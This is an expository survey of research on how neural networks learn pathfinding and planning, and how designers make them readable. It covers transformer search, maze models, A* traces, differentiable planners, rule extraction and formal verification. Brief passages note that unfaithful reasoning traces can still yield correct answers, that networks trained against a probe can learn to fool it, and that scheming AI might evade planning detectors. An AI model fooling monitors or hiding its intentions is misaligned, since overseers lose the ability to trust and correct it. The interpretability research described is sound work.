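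A transformer needs fewer layers if it can write down its intermediate steps, because it runs again for every token. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies this version of the task theoretically, for a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from goal to root, one node at a time, and then reverses it.

### Searching from every node at once

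Working backwards is harder when a node can have several predecessors. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on graphs with one-way edges and no cycles. The network must predict the next node on a path from a start to a goal. Like Brinkmann's network, it has six layers with one head each, but every position can attend to the whole sequence rather than only to earlier tokens.

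The algorithm they found keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph:

1. At first, each node's set contains only the node itself and its immediate surroundings.
2. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own.
3. After the last layer, the sets show which neighbour of the start leads to the goal.

On a chain of nodes numbered from 1, suppose node 1 has the set {1, 2, 3} and node 3 has the set {3, 4, 5}. After one merge, node 1 has {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The distance covered can double in each layer, whereas a deduction head adds one edge. The network merges sets for all nodes at the same time, including many that are irrelevant to the question. A* expands one node at a time and avoids most of the irrelevant ones.

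To find this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and measured the effect on the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. In almost all of the 2,000 inputs they tested, they traced an unbroken chain of merges from the start to the goal. The same procedure found no such algorithm in an untrained network, so it does not find merges in every network. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, which helps explain why a version trained on searches of up to 12 steps could do searches of 13 and 14 steps but no longer ones.

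Whether a network learned to search depended on its training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually a step or two away, and a network trained on 883 million such examples did poorly on longer searches. Another network trained on the same number of examples was nearly perfect, because the researchers had balanced the search lengths and removed patterns that allowed shortcuts.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for this kind of sensitivity. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two nodes are connected if the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most 3^L. Two layers can handle a diameter of 9, and three layers can handle 27. The method is equivalent to computing powers of the adjacency matrix,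 a table of which nodes share an edge. These powers show which nodes can be reached from one another in a given number of steps.

Training produces this method if most of the examples are within the network's capacity. Adding harder examples can make the learned algorithm worse, because examples beyond that capacity push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many edges each node has. When Ye and colleagues kept the training graphs within capacity, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

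Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. Even with good data, the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not need clearly less training to master the task. Letting the networks write out a search step by step made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not produce robust search, but concede that much larger models might behave differently. All their networks were small, so the experiments are better evidence about how this algorithm arises than about the limits of large models.

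### Finding the shortest path from distances between edges

Two-layer transformers learned the least familiar of these algorithms. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained them to find shortest paths in connected graphs with up to ten nodes, with loops allowed. The input lists the edges in random order, each followed by a marker token, and then gives the start and the target. The network reached 99.42 per cent accuracy on graphs not used in training, but one layer was not enough for the task.

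Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the usual shortest-path methods, which build up distances step by step, and found none. They proposed the following method instead, under the name Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Build the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph. Two nodes are joined if the original edges share an endpoint.
2. Give every edge a few coordinates, chosen so that edges near one another in the graph have similar coordinates.
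3. Compare each edge at the current node with each edge at the target, and find the pair with the smallest distance between them.
4. Move along the edge in that pair that touches the current node. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target is reached.

The coordinates come from the line graph's Laplacian, the matrix D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix containing each node's number of neighbours. Cohen and colleagues use a version rescaled so that nodes with many neighbours do not dominate. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to each node, and applying the matrix multiplies all these numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, the numbers change gradually from neighbour to neighbour, which makes them useful as coordinates.

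Take six nodes in a ring, numbered 1 to 6. The line graph is also a ring of six, and the two eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue place the edges at equal intervals around a circle. Edge 1–2 is at 0°, edge 2–3 at 60°, edge 3–4 at 120°, and so on to edge 6–1 at 300°. To get from node 1 to node 3, the method compares the two edges at node 1 with the two edges at node 3. On a circle of radius 1, the distances are:

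| Edge at node 1 | To edge 2–3 | To edge 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 6–1 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Edge 1–2 has the smallest distance, so the path goes to node 2. There, edge 2–3 connects the current node to the target. Its distance from itself is 0, and the path ends at node 3.

In A* terms, this method follows an estimate like h and ignores g. It also resembles the taxi-route model's goal compass, except that it measures distance through the graph, so two nearby squares separated by a wall would count as far apart.

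Several findings support the idea that the transformer does something similar. In its second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. The distances between the activations for different edges also correlate closely with the distances from the Laplacian (0.92 in a network with four heads). Cohen and colleagues predicted that a network would need more activations per position than the graph has edges. A graph with ten nodes has up to 45 edges, and a network with 64 activations per position learned the task, while one with 32 failed. The smaller network learned when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but failed at 35.

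These tests varied the size of the network and the graphs, but none intervened on the activations. Other methods that need a separate direction for every edge might lead to the same prediction. The researchers also programmed their method directly, and it found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of cases. About 80 per cent of graphs needed only one coordinate per edge. For the rest, they used more, apparently adding coordinates until the method succeeded, which would make it look more reliable than it is with a fixed rule for choosing the number. Even equally high accuracy would not prove that the network works this way, because any good pathfinding method gives mostly the same answers. It would be much stronger evidence if moving one edge's activations closer to the target's redirected the path.

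### How transformers encode a maze

Transformers can also take a maze as a list. In a format shared by several studies, the input gives the pairs of neighbouring squares joined by an open passage, in random order and separated by semicolons. The start and target follow, and the model then outputs the squares of the route.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, used linear probes to look for walls in a model with 9.6 million parameters. The activations at a single position, just before the route begins, were enough to reconstruct the maze from the second layer. They also found an attention head that mostly attended to squares one step away through an open passage.

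The model's routes sometimes crossed walls that the probes could find. On new 6×6 mazes without loops, 99.2 per cent of its routes ended at the target, but only 84.0 per cent kept to open passages throughout. The evidence from the probes was correlational, and later attempts to steer such models along the directions found by probes had little success.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They compared two models with about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. The models differ mainly in how they encode token order. The first learned a separate vector for each position, while the second rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two squares joined by a passage to the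 semicolon that follows them.

Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer. The second model represented each passage with a single feature. The first combined two features, one specific to the passage and one active at semicolons in general. Changing the activations along one probe direction would disturb both, which may be why the earlier interventions failed.

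The researchers then edited the models' internal representations of the mazes. Turning on the feature for a closed passage should make the model behave as if the passage were open, and turning off the feature for an open one should do the opposite. Adding passages generally worked better than removing them. In the first model, adding a passage changed the route correctly in 35 per cent of cases. Removing one always failed, because the test inputs contained one more passage than the model had seen in training, and it could not handle the longer sequence. Yet this model could often use an extra passage when the researchers added it to the activations rather than the input.

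These experiments are causal evidence for a map, but they do not show how the models use it to choose a route. Either model could climb from the goal, merge sets or do something else.

Still, the transformers studied have one step in common. The networks of Brinkmann and Spies first gather both ends of a connection in one position, and Cohen's network seems to do this too. Understanding one of these networks therefore helps a researcher know what to look for first in the next. But even this shared step produced one feature per passage in one of Spies's models and two in the other, and the later steps differed in every network where researchers could follow them.

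### Teaching a network to write out A*

Another approach is to train a network on the steps of an algorithm that people already understand. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) converted runs of A\* into text traces. A trace has an entry, with the values of g and h, for each time A\* adds a square to the open list or expands one. In the 5×5 example, expanding (2,3) would give "close 2 3 c1 c3", and adding (2,2) would give "create 2 2 c2 c4".

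Searchformer is a transformer trained to write out the trace of an A* search and then the route. It was then trained further to produce shorter traces that still led to an optimal route. The resulting model solves planning tasks in fewer search steps than the A* program it learned from.

Training a model to predict several steps ahead can also improve its pathfinding, even without the traces. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) tested this on the same kind of maze, on a 30×30 grid. A transformer with 15 million parameters, trained to predict only the next token, solved 13.3 per cent of the mazes. A model about half that size, trained to predict several steps ahead, solved 85.5 per cent without any traces. Adding traces helped next-token training considerably, but it still solved fewer mazes than multi-step training when both methods had 100,000 training mazes.

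A model that writes out an A* search is easier to understand than one that searches in its activations only if the written trace describes how the model gets its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with transformers of about 380 million parameters, each trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 squares. Their program replays a trace and rejects it at the first error, such as stepping into a wall or expanding a square that is not on the open list. They counted any legal route to the goal as correct, even if it was not the shortest.

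The model trained on mazes without loops solved 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7 per cent of its correct routes had a valid trace. For a model trained on mazes that could contain loops, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 per cent, so both models sometimes found a correct route after a faulty trace. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell as the search became longer. The model solved 16.2 per cent of the hardest mazes, and only 51.8 per cent of those correct routes had a valid trace. The test is strict, however, because a single error invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens.

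They then replaced each training maze's trace with one from a different maze but kept the correct route. If models learn to search by imitating A*, the swapped traces should ruin their training. The table gives the share of mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Routes only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Open caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
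| Loops possible | Same type | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Loops possible | Open caves with loops | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others or much better. In mixtures of the two kinds of trace, a small share of swapped traces reduced accuracy and a large share raised it again, so Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that traces help mainly by being consistent. They found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, and cite 2026 work by members of the same group that observed the same pattern in question answering.

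Further training with reinforcement learning improved the answers but did not reliably make the traces more accurate. For the model trained on mazes with possible loops, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the model trained on mazes without loops, validity stayed at around 98 per cent. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025), a position paper from the same group, argues that this is unsurprising because such training usually rewards only the final answer. Such a reward does not depend on how readable the weights are, either.

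Trace length was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. On mazes like those in training, the model without loops wrote longer traces where A* would have needed more steps, but this relationship disappeared on mazes of the other type. The model solved only five of 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves easily, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

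Swapping the traces was a causal intervention on the training data. It shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without traces that make sense, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. Testing that would require changing a trace as the model writes it and checking whether the route changes to match.

It is also unclear why irrelevant traces help so much. Perhaps the extra tokens give the network more positions to store intermediate results, as the register tokens do in Brinkmann's network. If so, the real search would be in the activations, and finding it would require probes and interventions even though the model had written out something that looks like A*.

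## Making a navigator readable: built-in structure, extracted code and proofs

Designers who want a readable navigator can train it to write out a search, build a known planning method into the network, train the network to report facts about its situation, or extract rules from its behaviour. They can also leave the network unreadable and try to prove that it obeys certain rules.

### Repairing A* by hand

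A* is the simplest readable navigator, so it helps to know where a trained agent does better. *Pathfinding in stochastic environments* (Skrynnik et al., 2022) compared the two on maps of cities and video game worlds. Obstacles appeared and disappeared at random, and only the 11×11 squares around the agent were visible. The planner added the visible squares to a map and reran A* before every move. The trained agent was a recurrent network trained for a billion steps. The table gives the share of trips that reached the goal.

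| Changing obstacles | A* | Adapted A* | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 25 | 38% | 88% | 93% |
| 100 | 12% | 65% | 74% |
| 200 | 7% | 45% | 45% |

Ordinary A* failed because it recorded every temporary obstacle as a permanent wall. If a square that was free earlier becomes blocked, the adapted version treats it as free again once it is out of sight. With 25 obstacles, this one extra rule recovers 50 of the 55 percentage points between A* and the trained agent. To repair the trained network in a similar way, someone would first have to find out how it stores information about obstacles.

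The trained agent still outperformed the adapted A* by up to 10 points at intermediate numbers of obstacles, although the adapted A* chose its moves eight to ten times as fast on the same processor. Both received a grid that already showed which squares were blocked. A robot with a camera has to produce that grid itself, and that is the step for which designers most need a component that learns.

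### Planners inside trainable networks

One way to combine learning with a known method is to make the planner part of the network. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, did this with value iteration, a standard method that computes how good it is to be in each position. It repeats one update for every position s:

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

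Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability that the action leads to position s′, and γ is the discount factor. In a simplified version for the 5×5 maze, the goal has a fixed value of 1, all other squares start at 0, and γ is 0.9. In every round, each open square is set to 0.9 times the highest value among its neighbours. The squares next to the goal are at 0.9 after one round, and the start is at 0.43 after eight.

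The agent then moves to the neighbour with the highest value. At (2,3), in front of the wall, the squares above and below both have 0.53, while the start has 0.43. If the agent goes up to (2,2), the next square up has 0.59, so it continues around the wall. The taxi model's goal compass would have sent it back and forth between (2,3) and (2,2).

Each round amounts to a convolution followed by a maximum. The kernels collect values from neighbouring squares, with one channel for each action, and the maximum picks the best action. Tamar and colleagues built this sequence into a network that repeats it a fixed number of times with the same weights. Training sets the weights of the kernels and two other parts, one that turns the picture of the maze into a map of rewards and one that turns the values at the agent's position into a move.

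They trained the network to imitate shortest paths and tested it on new grids. An ordinary convolutional network had the same training.

| Grid | Value iteration network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% |

The built-in structure therefore improved performance here, and the difference was even larger when both networks learned from reward. With that training, the value iteration network solved 82.5 per cent of 16×16 grids and the ordinary one 33.1 per cent. Sharing the same weights across rounds also seems to help. When each round had its own weights, success on 16×16 grids after imitation training fell to 95.6 per cent. With a fifth of the training data, it was 91.9 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent with shared weights.

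People can inspect the result because the designers know where the reward map is. Calling it a reward map does not ensure that it works as one, as Wentworth's argument about labels implies. Tamar and colleagues plotted it and found that it was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The values formed a slope that led around the obstacles to the goal.

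The part that produces the reward map is as hard to read as any other image network. In one experiment, it had to judge from overhead pictures of Mars which ground was too steep to cross. The whole network succeeded in 84.8 per cent of cases, compared with 90.3 per cent for a planner with a separate classifier trained on correct labels for steep ground. The second system had more clearly separated parts, but its training required elevation data.

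Value iteration reaches the optimal values if the rewards and transitions are correct and it runs for long enough, but the network guarantees neither condition. Its kernels are the same at every square, so they cannot represent a wall that blocks a particular move, and the reward map has to be used to discourage the move instead. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that agents using such networks often get stuck where no neighbouring square has a higher value. Longer routes also need more rounds, and training has to backpropagate through all of them, which *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) identifies as a major drawback of the design.

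*Path Planning using Neural A\* Search* (Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues, 2020) keeps the A* algorithm and learns only its costs. A convolutional network, the encoder, receives a map with the start and goal marked and gives every square a guidance cost between 0 and 1. A* then searches with these costs. Training compares the squares A* expands with those on a known good path, and penalises the encoder for path squares the search missed and for squares it expanded unnecessarily.

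Training requires calculating how each guidance cost affected the search. Yonetani and colleagues made this possible by representing the open list, g and h as grids of numbers and each step of A* as an operation on those grids. The search still follows the usual steps, and *Contrastive Diffusion Guidance for Spatial Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that only the encoder is trained.

The method, called Neural A*, expands far fewer squares than ordinary A*, but it often misses the shortest path.

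| Test maps | Reduction in squares expanded | Shortest path found |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32, one type of obstacle | 40.1% | 87.7% |
| 64×64, four such maps joined together | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| 64×64, city maps | 37.6% | 73.5% |

It misses shortest paths because g adds up guidance costs instead of distances. Eight moves onto squares that cost 0.5 each total 4, while ten moves onto squares that cost 0.3 each total 3, so the longer route has the lower total. The heuristic still counts a full unit for every move, so it can overestimate the remaining cost. A* is then not guaranteed to find even the route with the lowest guidance cost.

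If the walls are given, the search is still guaranteed to find a route whenever one exists, because it never expands a wall square and eventually tries every square it can reach. This is true whatever the encoder has learned, so nobody has to examine its weights to prove it. But the guarantee does not apply to real obstacles when the input is a photograph, because the encoder has to recognise them and give them high costs. If it misjudges a wall, the route may go straight through.

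A person can look at the guidance map and see what the encoder contributed. In one example, the encoder put high costs at the entrance to a U-shaped dead end when the goal was beyond it, but left the entrance open when the goal was inside. The map does not show how the encoder recognised the dead end. A map that looks mostly right at a glance can also be misleading, because a small gap in a wall can completely change the path A* returns.

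### Robots with separate modules

Designers can also divide a robot's software into modules, such as one that recognises objects, one that builds a map and one that plans a path. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) compared three designs in six homes new to the robot. The robot had to find an object of a given kind, such as a chair or a toilet, and stop within a metre of it.

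The modular system built a top-down map that included recognised objects, used a learned policy to decide where to explore, and planned a path there. The classical system was the same, including the learned network for recognising objects, except that it always explored the nearest unknown region. The end-to-end system was a single network that turned camera images and the name of the target object into moves. Each system made ten attempts per home.

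| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The drop in the last row looks larger than it was because the two figures come from different versions of the end-to-end system. Gervet and colleagues first tried four versions in one home, where the one that had scored 77 per cent in simulation failed all ten attempts. For the full comparison, they used the version that did best in that home, which had scored only 48 per cent in simulation. That version therefore dropped from 48 to 23 per cent. The modular and classical systems also differed by only six successes in 60 attempts.

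Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end system's poor results to the difference between simulated and real images. The modular system's exploration policy takes only the map as input, not the images, and the map looks much the same in simulation and in the real world. The researchers can also replace the object recogniser with one trained on real photographs without retraining the rest. They could trace most of the modular system's remaining errors to the depth sensor, which gave wrong readings for mirrors and television screens.

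Later work suggests that end-to-end learning can work outside simulation. *The One RING* (2024) describes a policy trained only in simulation, on many robot bodies, that worked on four unfamiliar robots in a real apartment without further training. It matched or outperformed policies specialised for one robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that end-to-end policies performed about as well as Nav2, a widely used classical system, at local navigation (getting past nearby obstacles). It is therefore uncertain whether modular designs still perform better, but they do still make faults easier to locate.

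In two studies of modular systems, researchers could tell which module was at fault without being able to read the network inside it. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) varied the modules separately and found that better perception often helped more than a better policy. *Learning Modular Policy for Multi-Floor Object Navigation* (2026) also identified perception as the bottleneck in simulation. When the researchers retrained the perception module for one office, the robot's success there rose from 2 of 15 attempts to all 15. They present this result as a demonstration rather than their main evidence, because the training data came from a digital reconstruction of the same office.

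Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, reduces what the network contributes to three numbers for each unexplored opening:

- P, the probability that the opening leads to the goal;
- R, the expected cost of reaching the goal through it if it does;
- E, the expected cost of exploring it and turning back if it does not.

The planner chooses the opening with the lowest expected cost, which is

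D + P × R + (1 − P) × (E + the expected cost of the best remaining option)

where D is the distance to the opening. Suppose there are two corridors, 15 metres apart, and the robot will certainly reach the goal through the second one it tries if the first is a dead end.

| Corridor | D | P | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.3 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0.9 | 15 | 10 |

Trying A first has an expected cost of 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (10 + 15 + 15) = 39. Trying B first has an expected cost of 10 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (10 + 15 + 20) = 28, so the robot goes to B. We can explain precisely why it did not choose A. Its estimate of P for A was 0.3, and it would have chosen A if that estimate had been above 0.85.

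Stein's system generates explanations of this kind automatically. It adjusts the network's weights until the planner prefers the other option, then reports how the estimates changed. It bases the adjustment on only the few estimates that matter most, so the explanation can be short without leaving out the changes behind the new decision. The same adjustment can correct the robot's behaviour. In simulated buildings based on real floor plans, Stein's agents had 9.1 per cent lower travel costs than a planner without learning, and 12.7 per cent lower after corrections.

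This method explains a decision in terms of the robot's estimates but does not explain the estimates. For example, a network might give corridor B a high probability because of green markings on the wall, and the explanation would not mention them. The method also assumes that the robot perceives its immediate surroundings perfectly.

### Training a network to describe its situation

Even when a single network does everything, designers can train it to produce a description alongside its moves. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) call their version STRAT in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on 60 tasks in a 9×9 grid world, where the agent sees only a 5×5 area and does not know the goal or the rules. The agent may have to bring other objects together in the right order to make the one it needs.

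STRAT adds an output that fills in five sentences at every step. They give the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, the last action and whether it brought the agent closer, and what the agent is carrying. The simulator provides the correct answers, and training penalises wrong words. The part that chooses moves never receives the text, but it uses the same internal activations as the text output, so learning to describe the situation can change how the agent represents it.

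STRAT did better than the same agent without readable output on all 15 medium tasks and about 40 per cent of the hard ones. The two did equally well on easy tasks, and both failed on the hardest. Text that described only the goal and subgoal helped little in the tasks Nasir and colleagues examined closely.

Nasir and colleagues say that the text gives a readable account of what the agent believes, but their evidence is incomplete. They show that probes extract facts such as the current subgoal more easily from STRAT's activations than from the ordinary agent's. But they do not report how often the sentences are correct, or test whether the agent acts on the information in them. This could be tested in the same way as for a probe, by changing the activations so that the text names a different goal and checking whether the agent goes there.

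One of the sentences also uses "closer" to mean that the agent's estimate of future reward has risen, though a reader would expect it to mean that the distance to the goal has fallen. In the 5×5 maze, an agent that steps up from (2,3) to start its detour moves further from the goal in a straight line, but a good estimate of future reward would rise. Training with measured distances worked about as well in tests by Nasir and colleagues, so designers could use "closer" to refer to distance instead.

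The method also requires a simulator that can work out the correct subgoals for every task. People who can write such a simulator already know a good deal about how to solve the task, so STRAT is most useful when the agent must act on less information than the simulator has.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the more ambitious proposal of using interpretability tools during training to choose what a network learns from each example. For instance, a language model trained on mathematical answers written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks down each update to the model into the labelled features that it would strengthen, then tries to keep the mathematics and leave out the pirate style.

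For the mouse in the cheese maze, this would mean strengthening its pursuit of cheese while blocking its attraction to the corner. Goodfire does not report such an experiment, and it would work only if researchers could recognise and separate the two tendencies early enough.

Goodfire rejects writing networks by hand and considers its approach compatible with Sutton's lesson, because training still discovers the contents. It warns that simply removing an unwanted direction from each update fails, because the network finds another way to represent the same thing. Similarly, a network rewarded for satisfying a probe can learn to fool it. Goodfire reports that it avoided this in its work on reducing false statements by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. It says current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

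### Extracting rules and writing code

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged, record what it does, and look for a simple program that does the same. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) search for the shortest set of logical rules consistent with a set of examples, each made up of a situation and the action the agent took in it.

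People first have to choose the vocabulary for the rules. One agent, which drives a car across a junction, receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. The researchers translated these numbers into statements such as "this vehicle is in the same lane" or "this vehicle is closer than a given distance". The method then produced rules for speeding up, slowing down and keeping a steady speed. According to these rules, the car adjusts its speed mainly based on its distance from crossing vehicles, and speeds up only when none is in the way.

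Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules fit by calculating an activation rate for each action. This is how often the rules called for the action when the agent took it. If a maze agent moves right 40 times, and the rule "go right if the square to the right is open" applies in 36 of those cases, the activation rate is 90 per cent. The measure does not penalise rules that also call for an action when the agent did something else. The rate would still be 90 per cent if the same rule also applied in 60 cases where the agent went up, and a rule to go right in every situation would score 100 per cent. The search for rules partly counteracts this, because each example also lists the actions that the agent did not take.

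Other measures show how much each statement in the vocabulary contributes and how much two sets of rules differ. Researchers can use them to follow how an agent's behaviour changes during training, even when its total reward stays the same.

The rules summarise what the agent does and need not resemble how it chooses its actions. They can include only what the vocabulary covers. In the small Sokoban level with the corridor, whether the first push is right depends on a box at the far end. Rules about the squares next to the agent could not capture this, however many examples the researchers collected. And if the vocabulary includes coordinates, the shortest rule for the 5×5 maze might be "go up at (2,3)", which is useless in any other maze.

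The drawback of extracting rules from a network depends on whether the network or the rules then choose the agent's moves. If the network still chooses them, its performance does not change, but the rules may describe its behavior incorrectly in some situations. If the rules replace the network, people can read exactly what the agent will do, but any difference from the network lowers performance, or occasionally raises it. Veronese and colleagues mention VIPER, an earlier method that turns a trained policy into a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions that ends in an action. Such a tree is easier to verify formally than a network. With camera images, however, another network is usually still needed to answer the questions.

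A language model could also write planning code directly, which would be a step towards the automated design that Flint hopes for. The safest part to delegate is the heuristic of A*. Suppose a model proposes this addition to Manhattan distance: if the agent and the goal are in the same row with a wall between them, add 2. A person can check this without knowing anything about the model. The route has to leave the row and come back, which takes at least two extra moves, so the heuristic remains admissible. Adding 4 would make it inadmissible, because a single step up and down may be enough to get around the wall. Even then, A* would find a route on any finite grid that has one, though perhaps not the shortest. The model's weights would remain unreadable, but the finished code would not use them.

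### What a proof about a network covers

People can also prove facts about a network's behavior without understanding how it works. In formal verification, they specify a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A program then either proves that the property holds for every input in the range or finds an input for which it fails.

Take a very small network that decides whether a robot should drive forward or turn. Its only input is x, the distance in metres to the wall ahead, and its output is

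s = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(2 − x)

The robot drives forward if s is positive and turns otherwise. We want to prove that it always turns when the wall is at most a metre away. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives 2 − x, which is between 1 and 2. So s is between −2 and −1, and the robot turns. This argument covers infinitely many distances, which testing could not do. The stronger property that the robot turns whenever the wall is less than 2 metres away is false. At 1.8 metres, s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the robot drives forward.

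The proof works because each ReLU has two states, passing its input on or outputting 0. Once the states of all the units are fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But the number of combinations can double with every unit. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became a standard test case for this reason. Researchers trained experimental networks for it with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations.

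Reluplex, a 2017 verification program, made such networks manageable by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Researchers used it to prove, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is nearby and approaching from the left. The Sokoban agent is much larger, with 9,600 activations in its channels on a 10×10 board.

The proof for A* covers the whole route on every grid of every size, whereas a proof about a network covers one set of weights, one range of inputs, and usually a single decision. A proof that a robot never drives into a nearby wall does not show that it will reach the goal, since a robot that turned on the spot forever would also never hit a wall. To prove that an agent reaches the goal, people would have to follow each decision and its effect on the maze and on any memory the agent keeps. After further training,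 they would have to verify the new weights.

A proof also requires people to state the range of inputs it covers. This is easy for the distance to a wall, or for the position and speed of another aircraft. It is far harder for camera images, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a wall less than a metre away. A network could estimate the distance from the image and pass it to a verified controller, but the proof would hold only when the estimate was right.

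## The work that interpretation takes, and whether it extends to larger models

Reading a network's algorithm means finding out what its parts do, whereas a proof about the network can treat it as a formula to check. Researchers have worked out the algorithm most fully for the Sokoban agent, which has 1.28 million parameters. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues compare it with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, about 97 times as many. They say that a small network makes interpretability research easier. Many language models now in use are far larger than GPT-2 small.

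### What made the Sokoban network readable

Size was only part of the reason. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the Sokoban papers, pointed out in an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, that the network's hidden state has the same layout as the board. Researchers therefore knew where to look for information about a given square.

Sokoban also made interpretation easier. It has a few exact rules, levels are easy to generate, and anyone can check after a game where each box went. The researchers could also guess the relevant concepts in advance, because any plan for a box has to specify which way to push it from each square. In Mini PacMan, where the right concept was less obvious, Bush and colleagues found little with their probes until they changed the concept they were probing for.

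Garriga-Alonso's team had started with a network that solved mazes by filling dead ends, but he came to think mazes were too easy a case. Only the agent's position can change in a maze, and the network has activations for every position, so it can represent every possible state at once. Sokoban has far too many box arrangements for that, which makes it a better test of planning.

### Reading 96 channels by hand

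Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by inspecting every one themselves, with the earlier work on probes as a guide.

If inspecting a channel took ten minutes (an invented figure), the Sokoban network's 96 channels would take 16 hours. A chess network with 15 layers and 768 activations per square in each layer would have 11,520 channels, which would take 1,920 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Superposition could still make this inspection useless.

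Garriga-Alonso described the Sokoban network as a "model organism", a simple system that researchers study to learn about more complex ones. He hoped to reverse-engineer it completely, use the result to form hypotheses about somewhat larger models, and move on quickly to the most advanced language models. His ultimate aim was to detect scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals and hides its intentions from developers or users.

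He had expected planning to be recognisable inside a network. A planner would predict the outcomes of several possible actions, score each one and choose the action with the highest score. Even if researchers did not understand how the network represented the outcomes, they could look for the place where it picks the best of many numbers. They could then catalogue thousands of such places in a large model, or set them to zero to prevent it from pursuing long-term goals.

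By the time of the interview, Garriga-Alonso was less sure. He thought an AI might do whatever seems likely to make it look trustworthy at each moment, which takes little planning, so a detector for planning could miss it. Filan replied that an AI trying to get past complicated safeguards might still need to plan a lot. Garriga-Alonso agreed, and concluded that his idea of what planning looks like was probably wrong but that planning was still worth studying.

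The Sokoban agent gives another reason to doubt the original idea. It never scores complete plans, so a search for a list of such scores would have found nothing, even in this small planner.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence from a larger game-playing network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with an external search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network that proposes moves. It has 109 million parameters and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without external search. It learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its training rewarded moves that search would favour.

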